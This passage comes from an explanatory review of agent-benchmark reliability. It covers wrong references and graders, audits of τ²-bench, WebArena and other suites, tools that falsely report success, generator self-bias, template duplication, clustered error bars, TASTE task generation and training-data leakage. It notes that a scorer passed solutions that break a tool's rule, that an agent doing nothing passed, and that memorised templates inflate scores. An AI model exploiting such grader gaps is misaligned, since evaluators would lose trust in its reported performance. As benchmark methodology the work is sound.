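In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and wants to know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the correct state. The scorer failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer was canceling. An agent that misread the request in the same way as the reference would have passed. (The audit lists this case under the retail domain, although it concerns flights, so the count for that domain may be slightly off.)

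The opposite error occurred when a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing either return. The expected database was the same as the original, so the agent passed, as an agent that did nothing would have. Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were wrong failures and three were wrong passes.

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran only one agent on each benchmark, and a different agent would have produced a different count. A task with a wrong reference leads to a wrong verdict only if the agent completes the task correctly. If the agent fails anyway, the verdict is right by accident and the wrong reference goes unnoticed. The share of faulty tasks may therefore be higher than the share of wrong verdicts.

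In 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same setup, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks passed independently with a probability of 69.4%, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. Because real tasks differ in difficulty, the scores should vary less than this, but they didn't. Part of the variation comes from the agent and part from the judge, which writes new criteria for every task on every run.

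Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined only failures, using 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop work had scored as failed. Two language models labeled every run, and two groups of people independently labeled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the failures (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 of these the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in the other seven the task was impossible as it stood.

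The causes differed by benchmark. WebArena's answer matching wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, also had 5 wrong verdicts in 23 runs, from problems such as a search engine that was down or required proof that the visitor was human. The battery task comes from OSWorld. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but with so few runs its true error rate could still be about 12%.

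### What automated auditors find

Experts have limited time for such audits, so two teams had language models look for faults. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's question, reference solution, evaluation script and environment settings in a single prompt and has it look for contradictions between them. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed, even though nine subject experts had taken part in several rounds of review before release.

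Tu and colleagues compared their model-based audit with independent expert revisions of BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. The experts had re-reviewed 50 tasks and revised 17 (34%), although the benchmark had already been through an independent review before publication. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate problems, and five models together found 20 of them. The audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. At a similar price per task, a builder could audit two items from each of GeoLLM-QA's 25 templates for about the same amount.

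The audit by Wang and colleagues is much larger, covering 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's files and reported major problems, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% for math, 20.6% for agentic and tool-use benchmarks, and 42.2% for safety benchmarks. Another 20.3% of the agentic tasks had only minor problems, which an expert could work around.

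Some of these reports are false alarms. People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% exactly right and 91% at least partly right. Correcting for this would lower the rate for agentic tasks from 20.6% to between 15% and 19%. The auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems, and the auditor identified only 14 of them exactly, even with records of agents' runs. Since false alarms raise the measured rate and missed faults lower it, the true rate for agentic tasks may well be close to 20%.

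Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without records of agents' runs. From the files alone, the auditor found only about half of the major problems that it found when it also had the records. Someone who audits a new benchmark before any agent has attempted it should expect to miss many faults.

τ-bench Verified, the corrected edition of the τ²-bench tasks, provides one more estimate. The invalid tasks that Keren and colleagues used to test their verifier make up 16% of the airline tasks (8 of 50) and 8% of the retail tasks (9 of 114). Their counts imply that 28 more retail tasks needed only a minor correction, such as capitalizing a word.

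### Tools that report work they have not done

All these audits assume the tools work. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested that assumption for 34 tools in four benchmarks. They turned each tool's description into a list of conditions, such as what must be true before a call and what the call should change. For three of the benchmarks, a program called the tools in a fresh environment and compared the data before and after. For the fourth, they read the code by hand. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

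The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the tool replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but the record stays the same, as an agent would find if it checked afterwards. The paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader then treats the tool's message as evidence that the change was made. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent wrote a correct request.

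In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the refuel_data tool adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its description, the line must be active, but someone had disabled the check for this in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool for a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and billed the customer $80.

The full telecom file contains 2,285 generated tasks, and the reference solutions for 1,120 of them call this tool. No reference solution calls it for an inactive line, so the fault does not affect them. To test whether the scorer would detect an agent breaking the rule, the researchers altered each of the 1,120 solutions to suspend the line, add the data and resume the line. The scorer passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool and failed all 1,120 after the researchers repaired it. The scorer can therefore pass a solution that breaks the rule, but the test does not show that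 agents often break it. The published τ²-bench results also use only about 114 of the telecom tasks.

The seven defects in 34 tools can't be used to estimate a general rate, because the researchers already knew or suspected some of them. The only complete count is for AgentDojo, a security benchmark, where at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behave differently from their descriptions. One can make a scheduled payment recurring but can't turn recurrence off, and it reports an update either way. The automatic checker also missed most of the defects the researchers planted as a test, so other tools may have undetected defects.

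A broken tool can be especially hard to notice in a generated benchmark because the same tool produces the reference answer. Suppose GeoLLM-Engine's date filter ignored its arguments. The reference map would show images from every year. An agent that called the filter correctly would produce the same map and pass, but so would an agent that skipped the filter. If the generator attempted the task ten times, all ten maps would match, and only someone who checked the dates on the map would see the problem.

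### Which rates apply to generated benchmarks

Most of these figures come from human-written or mixed benchmarks, so they are a poor guide to template-generated tasks.

| Audit | How the tasks were made | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | mainly by people for τ²-bench retail; not reported for the others | 18.5% | wrong verdicts on one agent's runs |
| Dong and colleagues | from human templates and values for WebArena; not reported for the others | 15.3% | wrong verdicts among recorded failures |
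| Tu and colleagues, BIXBench | by people, with expert review | 34% | tasks that experts revised |
| Wang and colleagues, agentic tasks | a mixture of 23 benchmarks | 20.6% | major problems reported by a model |
| τ-bench Verified | mainly by people | 16% airline, 8% retail | invalid tasks |

Wang and colleagues also excluded remote sensing from their audit, so it contains no benchmark like GeoLLM-QA.

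The rates for model-written items vary even more. In VoiceAgentBench, annotators found 2.2% of the checked references wrong, while in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* the figure was 38%. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of question-answering benchmarks, seven models wrote math questions with answers, and another model, o3-mini, judged 12.3% of the answers wrong. The rate depends mostly on how a builder produces and checks the references, so the only reliable figure for a new benchmark is one measured on a sample of its own items.

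### What faulty items do to a score

Suppose that a fraction e of the items is faulty. An agent succeeds on a share s of the sound items and passes a share b of the faulty ones. Its observed score is

observed score = (1 − e)s + eb

If no agent ever passes a faulty item, b is zero and the damage is modest, because every score shrinks by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. With e = 0.10, a perfect agent scores 90%, and the missing 10% may be mistaken for room to improve.

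The ranking can change when agents differ in b. Take e = 0.10 and two agents:

- Agent A solves 80% of the sound items and passes half of the faulty ones. It scores 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77.
- Agent B solves 82% of the sound items and passes none of the faulty ones. It scores 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738.

Agent A comes out more than three points ahead, although B is better. In general, A overtakes B if

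s_B − s_A < (b_A − b_B) × e / (1 − e)

With these values of b, faulty items can hide a true lead of up to 5.6 points if they make up 10% of the benchmark, and up to 12.5 points if they make up 20%.

A small version of this appears in Tool-Veritas, a 70-task benchmark that Vaghasiya and colleagues built after their audit. Its verdicts agreed with experts on 95.5% of runs, a higher rate than for any of the four benchmarks they had audited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 officially passed 66 tasks and MiniMax-M3 passed 62, but the experts judged that both had passed 66. All the benchmark's errors were runs it failed and the experts passed, and none happened to be Sonnet's.

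Faulty items also matter more as agents improve. If 5% of the items are faulty and no agent passes them, they account for about 7% of the failures of an agent that solves 35% of the sound items, and just over half of the failures of one that solves 95%. The 15.3% that Dong and colleagues measured would probably have been higher if the agents in their sample had been stronger.

To estimate the effect on real scores, Wang and colleagues removed the suspect tasks. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Scores would also rise if the auditor tended to flag tasks that were merely hard, which was a particular risk because it could see which runs had failed. The researchers tested whether agents' failures were driving the extra findings and concluded that they were not.

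In a template-generated benchmark, a faulty template affects every item made from it. One faulty template out of GeoLLM-QA's 25 would spoil about 40 of its 1,000 items, raising e from 0 to 0.04. If the template is ambiguous, an agent that always takes the stored reading passes all 40, while an equally good agent that always takes the other reading fails them all. Their scores then differ by four points. For scores around 80%, the standard error on 1,000 independent items is only 1.3 points, so the gap would look like a real difference between the agents.

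This also makes the share of bad items hard to predict. If each template has a 10% chance of being faulty, the expected share is 10%, the same as if each item independently had that chance. With 1,000 independent items, the actual share would almost certainly fall between 7% and 13%. With 25 templates, there is a 7% chance that none is faulty and a 10% chance that five or more are, which would spoil at least a fifth of the benchmark.

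### Whether a benchmark favors its generator

The agent most likely to match a wrong reference is the model that wrote it, so generators could have an unusually high b on their own benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues measured the advantage that seven models from 2024 and early 2025 had on their own benchmarks. Each model wrote a benchmark and took all seven. To allow for differences in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divided a model's accuracy on its own benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same questions, then subtracted the same ratio for an established benchmark made by people. The difference was 0.103 for math and 0.058 for language understanding. If the average model scored 60% on a set of math questions, the model that wrote them would score about six points too high.

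They then measured three possible causes separately. To isolate wrong answers, they kept the human questions but used the model's own answers as the reference. To isolate phrasing, they had the model reword the human questions and kept the human answers. To test the choice of subject matter, they used the model's questions but had o3-mini reword and answer them in place of people.

| Source of the advantage | Math | Language understanding |
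|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the model repeats | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subjects that suit the model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Familiar phrasing | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Measured total | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The parts overlap, since they add up to more than the total, but wrong answers are clearly the largest. These questions didn't involve tools, so results might differ for an agent benchmark. Still, the same mechanism should apply wherever a model supplies the reference solutions. ToolQA's programs would avoid it, because no model's mistakes enter the answers.

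*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separates the advantage a model gets by writing a test from the one it gets by grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. When an independent program graded the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, every model came first on its own benchmark, and the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places in a ranking of only three models.

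Xu's team also found that models wrote easier texts when they had to supply a reference translation at the same time. For Bemba, Gemini's average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. A generator that has to write a question and its solution together could likewise avoid questions it can't solve, which would add to the effect of any later filter that selects easy items. The languages tested were an extreme choice, though. All three models translate widely used languages almost perfectly, which makes the bias hard to measure there.

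Singh and colleagues warned about this risk in GeoLLM-Engine, where GPT-4 Turbo produced the references. With ReAct prompting and examples, GPT-4 Turbo led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 7.6 points on that benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on GeoLLM-QA, where people validated the answers. The difference is consistent with a bias toward the model that produced the references, but it is weak evidence. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and GPT-4 Turbo was the stronger model, so it may have deserved the larger lead. Both models also came from OpenAI, and a strong model from another developer would have made a better comparison.

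### A generator that did badly on its own tasks

The results of TASTE seem to point the other way. Keren and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash to write and verify their tasks and Gemini-3-Pro to make them harder, for example by adding a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. They then tested six agents on the new tasks and on the corrected τ²-bench. Averaged over the airline, retail and telecom domains, the success rates changed as follows:

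| Agent | With Gemini-3-Flash as the simulated user | With GPT-5.2 as the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83% → 44% | 88% → 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% → 63% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% → 51% | 63% → 47% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 57% → 28% | 57% → 40% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 50% → 45% | 65% → 50% |
| Qwen-32B | 46% → 26% | 40% → 27% |

The two Gemini agents lost the most points on the new tasks, whichever model simulated the customer. Gemini-3-Flash fell from first place to fourth when a Gemini model played the customer, but stayed first when GPT-5.2 did.

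These results show that a model can write a benchmark and still do poorly on it. They don't rule out generator bias, since TASTE removes its main source. The reference tool sequence exists before Gemini writes the task, so Gemini has fewer opportunities to put its own wrong answers into the reference.

The hardening step may even disadvantage models related to the generator. A model looking for ways to confuse an agent might find the ones that confuse models like itself. Keren and colleagues also chose Gemini for this step because its versions cut the success of two test agents by 36% to 55%, while GPT-5.2's versions cut it by 16% to 37%. Selecting tasks by how badly particular agents do on them tends to disadvantage those agents. But Gemini-3-Flash's large drop has simpler explanations. It had the highest scores on the old tasks, so its scores had the most room to fall, and they may have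 overstated its ability.

A proper test would have several models each generate and harden a set of tasks in the same environment. Every agent would then attempt every set, to show whether each one does better or worse on its own set than its results on the others predict. TASTE has no such comparison, and Keren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how much the choice of generator and verifier matters.

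### Using several generators

The usual remedy is to divide the work among several models, so that no single one sets the whole test. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the generators first pool topic ideas, reword one another's questions and compare answers before settling on a reference answer. On math questions, these steps alone cut the average self-bias by only about a sixth. Mixing the resulting benchmarks reduced it much more, to 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Scores on the mixed benchmark correlated with scores on a human-made one at 0.909 with three generators and 0.937 with seven. Giving less weight to generators whose results disagree with the rest lowered the self-bias slightly further, to 0.005 with seven. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

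Mixing generators makes the errors fairer but removes few of them. Even after the generators had compared answers, the share of correct references rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than a tenth were still wrong. Mixing also doesn't help a model from a developer with no generator in the mix, because each generator benefits from its own portion of the wrong answers and that model has none.

For a template-generated benchmark, it makes more sense to compute the references with programs and use several models for the wording and the choice of values. The builder can also publish which model wrote each item, so that anyone can recompute an agent's score without the items written by the agent's own model or a closely related one. If three models each write a third of 1,000 items, a score of about 80% on one model's items has a standard error of at least two points. That is precise enough to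 detect a bias of ten points, but not one of two or three.

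## Duplicates and the effective size of the benchmark

Even a benchmark with no wrong items can measure less precisely than its item count suggests, because many of the items may repeat one another. The repetition can be in the text, the request or the tool sequence:

| What repeats | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The generator writes the Ancona question twice | Hashing, n-gram overlap |
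| The request, in other words | "Show me on the map where YOLO detects fishing vessels in the xview3 images around Ancona" | Embedding similarity |
| The tool sequence, for a different request | The Ancona question with Bergen as the place | Edit distance between tool sequences |

### Finding the repetition

A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. A program can therefore find exact copies among 100,000 questions without comparing every pair. It should ignore capitals, spacing and punctuation, because changing a single character changes the code.

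An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The overlap between two questions is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined. The first sentence of the Ancona question and the same sentence with Bergen in place of Ancona share 10 of 12 three-word runs, or 83%. The paraphrase in the table shares only 3 of 22 with the original, or 14%. N-gram overlap is good at finding near-copies but can miss a paraphrase.

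An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 118 maintenance rules for industrial equipment, in order to take wrong answer options from unrelated rules. To find duplicates, a builder would set a similarity threshold and examine every pair above it. The pair of Bergen and Ancona questions would probably be above the threshold too, since they differ by one word. If the generator model listed its slot values, a program can separate paraphrases from pairs like this one, because a paraphrase has the same values as the original.

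The edit distance between two tool sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For the Ancona and Bergen questions it is zero. Keren and colleagues found that counting every edit equally grouped unrelated tasks together, so they made some replacements cheaper:

| Edit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace a tool with one that does a similar job, such as a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights | 0.33 |
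| Replace a tool with a different one of the same type (both read data, or both change it) | 0.66 |
| Replace a tool with one of the other type | 1 |
| Insert or delete a tool | 1 |

Edit distance depends on the order of the calls even when the order does not affect the result. In GeoLLM-Engine's golf-course request, swapping the date and category filters would add 0.66 to the distance without changing the map. The distance also does not account for the calls' arguments, although an agent might handle Ancona and fail on a place name that two towns share. Edit distance can therefore identify items that may be redundant, but only agents' results can confirm that they are.

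### When repetition is useful

Measuring consistency requires repeating questions. De Silva and colleagues rewrote their hardest multiple-choice questions with new wording and a new order of options. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.7% on the originals and 59.9% on the new versions, but it answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly in both. It therefore got about 23% of the questions right in just one version, which can't be seen from the two averages alone.

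Repeated attempts at the same task have a similar use. On TASTE's airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 56% of the time, but in all three attempts on only 28% of the tasks.

A builder who includes repeats for this purpose should report the average for each template family, the share of families in which the agent passed every variant, and the number of variants, since passing every variant is harder when there are more of them. The main score should count each family as one observation.

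*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times and analyses the share of answers for each scenario. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 (√30) times too small, because the 30 runs of each scenario hardly differ. Repeated judgments by a model have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

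### Why more variants add little precision

Suppose an agent passes each item with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between its results on two items from the same template. If ρ is 1, the agent passes either all the items from a template or none of them, while if ρ is 0, passing one item doesn't change its chance of passing another from the same template.

In a family of m items, the variance of the number passed is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p):

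variance = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent items the bracket would be 1. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it in the same way for repeated samples from a model. Dividing the number of items N by the design effect gives the effective size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

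GeoLLM-QA has 1,000 items from 25 templates, so m averages 40. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 12.7 and the effective size about 79. For an agent that scores 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 5.6 points, and the 95% interval widens from about ±3 to ±11.

The next table keeps the 25 templates and the assumed ρ, and varies the number of items per template.

| Items per template | Total items | Effective size | Standard error at a 50% score |
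|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 53 | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 250 | 68 | 6.1 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 79 | 5.6 points |
| 400 | 10,000 | 83 | 5.5 points |

The effective size can't exceed the number of templates divided by ρ (83 here), however many variants the generator writes. Going from 250 to 1,000 items quadruples the cost of every test and reduces the error by half a point. A hundred templates with ten items each would also make 1,000 items, but with an effective size of 270 and an error of 3.0 points.

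The second row also applies to GeoLLM-QA's 100 perturbed questions if they are spread evenly over the templates. The standard error of a 50% refusal rate is then 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5 if the questions were independent.

These calculations treat the 25 templates as a random sample of possible templates. This makes sense for predicting how an agent will do on remote-sensing work in general. However, Singh and colleagues chose their templates to cover a wide range, which may make the true error smaller. For someone interested only in those 25 kinds of request, differences between templates aren't a source of error, so extra variants are more useful.

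### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that measures the effect of related questions directly, so nobody has to assume a value for ρ. Let s_ic be the score on item i in family c, s̄ the overall average, n the number of items and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

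The sum covers every pair of items in the same family. A pair adds to the error when both scores are above average or both are below, and reduces it when one is above and the other below.

When all families are the same size, this is almost the same as treating the agent's average on each family as a single observation. For GeoLLM-QA, a builder would calculate 25 success rates, find their standard deviation and divide it by √25. If the standard deviation is 28 points, the standard error is 5.6 points.

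To compare two agents on the same items, the builder should take the difference between their scores on each template and compute the standard error of the mean of those 25 differences. A template that is equally hard for both agents then adds nothing to the error.

Treating the rule rather than the question as the independent unit can change a conclusion. De Silva and colleagues tested whether the top model, Claude Opus 4.6, really did better than the runner-up on 5,180 questions generated from their 118 rules. The p-value was 0.15 when they treated every question as independent but 0.51 when they used the rule as the unit, so the lead could easily be chance. They also ranked the models by head-to-head results, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out clearly first. However, they calculated the uncertainty in that ranking by resampling single questions, and the rule-level test does not support such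 a clear lead. The software that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* avoids this error by resampling whole clusters.

Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For GeoLLM-QA, that would mean "1,000 items, 25 templates".

### How strong the correlation is

Singh and colleagues report neither error bars nor results by template, so GeoLLM-QA's correlation is unknown. Other benchmarks give some idea of the range. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three of them. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured correlations in two more, including GSM-Symbolic, which puts new values into templates made from grade-school math problems.

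| Benchmark | Source | What related items share | Items per group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Qiu | the software project | 42 | 0.03 |
| RACE-H | Miller | a reading passage | 3.3 | about 0.1 |
| DiagnosticIQ | De Silva and colleagues | a maintenance rule | 44 | about 0.2 |
| MGSM | Miller | a math problem, translated into ten languages | 10 | about 0.3 |
| DROP | Miller | a reading passage | 16 | about 0.5 |
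| GSM-Symbolic | Qiu | a template, with new values | 20 | 0.74 |

The values marked "about" are calculated from the published errors or intervals on the assumption that all groups are the same size. On DROP, for example, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the design effect is 3.05², or 9.3.

De Silva and colleagues give a much higher correlation for DiagnosticIQ, 0.896, and an effective size of about 130. Those figures don't fit their confidence intervals, which are 3.2 times wider when calculated by rule. A correlation of 0.896 would make them about six times wider. The intervals imply an effective size of roughly 500. The 0.896 figure may be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, which is higher than the correlation between two single questions whenever that correlation is positive.

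GSM-Symbolic is built most like GeoLLM-QA, but its correlation is probably too high for a typical agent test. Qiu used one small math model from 2024 and averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in a single attempt. GeoLLM-QA's effective size would be 114 with a correlation of 0.2 and 33 with a correlation of 0.74. The assumed 0.3 is therefore plausible, but only a calculation from GeoLLM-QA's own results could confirm it.

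### Too few templates to estimate the error

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu varied the number of templates used to produce a set of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, drew 1,000 sets for each number, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool.

| Templates × problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval correct | Interval from resampling templates correct |
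|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary interval missed the true value about half the time. Resampling whole templates helped a great deal, but the intervals still missed too often, because ten templates give a poor estimate of how much templates differ. Intervals for a benchmark with 25 templates are probably slightly more reliable than those in the third row. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) similarly warns that standard formulas usually give error bars that are too narrow on small benchmarks. A benchmark with 25 templates counts as small here, even if it has 1,000 variants.

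Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other questions, ideally from at least 15 sources, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten templates, this correction raised the share of correct intervals to 93%. The correction worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

The templates may also be related to each other. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original problems, and Qiu had to group them by original problem to keep the test data separate from the data used to estimate ρ. An agent benchmark has the same issue if one template is for finding ships near a port and another adds only a restriction to a given month.

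### GeoLLM-Engine's size test

In early 2024, Singh and colleagues tested how the size of GeoLLM-Engine affected success rates. With GPT-4 Turbo, the rates hardly changed as the benchmark grew from 500 to 10,000 tasks. They then ran one configuration on the full benchmark of 100,000 queries, and it succeeded on 76.81% of them, compared with 77.35% of 10,000.

This result is to be expected if both sets come from the same generator and the same 250 original queries. Even if every query were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.54 could easily be due to chance. The result shows that 10,000 queries were enough to estimate the average for this particular mixture of tasks.

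A stable average does not show that the mixture covers what users need. If a generator produced 100,000 variants of a single template, the average would be just as stable, but the benchmark would still test only one kind of request. The larger set may even be simpler than the team's own 250 queries it came from, since its prompts need about 5.2 tool calls each and those queries averaged seven or eight.

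A test of coverage would count the distinct tool sequences at 500, 10,000 and 100,000 queries. If the count stops rising, the generator is only repeating earlier tool sequences. Another test would remove a random half of the original queries, along with everything made from them, and score the agents again. A large change in the scores would mean the result depends heavily on which original queries the team wrote.

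### Choosing the tool sequences first

To increase coverage, TASTE, the method by Keren and colleagues, extends the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench in three steps.

**Sampling.** A small statistical model builds each sequence one tool at a time, based on the previous two tools. It keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences:

P(next tool | last two tools) ∝ S⁺ / S⁻

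S⁺ is how often the tool followed those two in plausible sequences, as a smoothed proportion, and S⁻ is the same for implausible ones. An exponent that shrinks during training controls how strongly the ratio affects the choice. Gemini-3-Flash judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic request and identifies the steps that make no sense, such as changing a reservation after canceling it. The program updates the counts and repeats the process, 3,000 times in all, starting from the sequences already in τ²-bench.

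In the airline domain, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences made by picking tools at random, 16.7% of those from a model that had seen only the original sequences, and 86.7% of those from the fully trained model. All three percentages match whole-number counts out of 30, so the samples may have been as small as 30. The same judge was used to train the model.

**Clustering.** The trained model produces 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 calls. A program groups them by weighted edit distance into one cluster per benchmark task, with 50 clusters for airline and 114 for each of the other two. It then takes the medoid of each cluster, which is the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others. This avoids near-duplicates and odd sequences at the edge of a cluster. If the judge rejects a medoid, the next-closest sequence replaces it.

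To write each task, a language model invents a customer with a reason for every call in the sequence, then adds the necessary records to the database. The task must pass automatic checks, a review against the company's policy and an attempt by the verifier agent before another model makes it harder.

Some of the resulting stories are strained. In one retail task, before the hardening step, a customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the third time because they "accidentally closed the previous one". The sequence apparently contained the same call three times, so the model had to write a reason for the repetition. An author who starts from a customer's problem is unlikely to write that request.

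Keren and colleagues measured coverage before and after:

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tool sequences | 30 → 50 (of 50) | 75 → 114 (of 114) | 94 → 114 (of 114) |
| Distinct pairs of consecutive tools | 20 → 133 | 65 → 127 | 57 → 279 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 → 0.78 | 0.39 → 0.65 | 0.38 → 0.71 |
| Average weighted edit distance | 3.76 → 8.42 | 4.89 → 7.07 | 4.32 → 5.50 |
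| Evenness of tool use | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.80 |
| Average number of calls | 2.8 → 11.4 | 4.8 → 10.7 | 4.5 → 6.5 |

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct sequences of consecutive tools divided by the total number of sequences, averaged over sequences of two to six tools. Evenness is the entropy of tool use, scaled so that 1 means the tasks use every tool equally often. The telecom figures count only tools that change something.

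The original tasks, mainly written by people, were repetitive, with 50 airline tasks sharing 30 sequences. Part of the improvement comes from the greater length of the new sequences (last row of the table). The new airline sequences are four times as long, which gives them more room to differ. Edit distance divided by the average number of calls fell in all three domains. The new sequences are also all distinct because the method allows no repeats in the pool.

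In a smaller comparison, Keren and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the airline's policy, the tool descriptions and the original sequences, and asked it for 100 airline tool sequences. They compared these with 100 sequences of the same lengths from TASTE's statistical model.

| Measure | Direct prompting | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 56 | 68 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.49 | 0.84 |
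| Average weighted edit distance | 3.34 | 3.51 |
| Evenness of tool use | 0.904 | 0.865 |

TASTE did much better than GPT-6 Luna on the type-token ratio, slightly better on edit distance and slightly worse on evenness. GPT-6 Luna used the tools a little more evenly but repeated the same patterns more often. However, the comparison covers a single run, and nobody checked whether the sequences were plausible or turned them into tasks. This matters because picking tools at random would also produce varied sequences, most of them useless.

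Keren and colleagues don't report how strongly agents' results correlate between tasks with similar sequences. TASTE's tasks clearly use more combinations of tools, but how much this increases the benchmark's effective size is unknown.

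## Leakage into training data

Items generated from the same template resemble each other, which limits how much precision they add. The resemblance also makes leaks harder to contain, because training on a few leaked items can help a model with the rest.

### What can leak

A benchmark's questions, answers, templates or generator code can leak into training data, and each helps a model in a different way.

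| What leaks | What a model can learn from it | Does it help with new slot values? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | what kinds of request to expect | slightly |
| Questions with final answers | the answers | rarely |
| Questions with reference tool sequences | the answers and worked solutions | yes, if the model generalizes from them |
| A template with its solution | the procedure for the whole family | yes |
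| The generating code | the procedure, and any number of solved practice items | yes |

Item-level memorization means a model has learned the answer to a particular question. In ToolQA's flight example, it might have learned that the flight from LAX to MDW on January 9, 2022 was not canceled. Changing the date makes that knowledge useless. Template-level memorization means a model has learned the steps for looking up a flight in the table, which work for every date.

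Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a clear case in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A test question says that Emil is 19, and that when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. It asks for the sum of the father's and brother's ages now. A training question has the same structure, with Diane, who is 16 now and will be 30. If b is the person's age now and a the later age, the answer to both is

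2a + a/2 − 2(a − b) = a/2 + 2b

This gives 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. A model that has learned the formula can answer every variant without working out anyone's age, and testers cannot detect this by changing the numbers.

Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is used for. If a company wants an agent to handle 25 known kinds of map request, knowing the procedure for each is the skill the agent needs. But if the score is used to predict how an agent will handle new kinds of request, practice on the templates makes the prediction too optimistic.

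### Routes into a model

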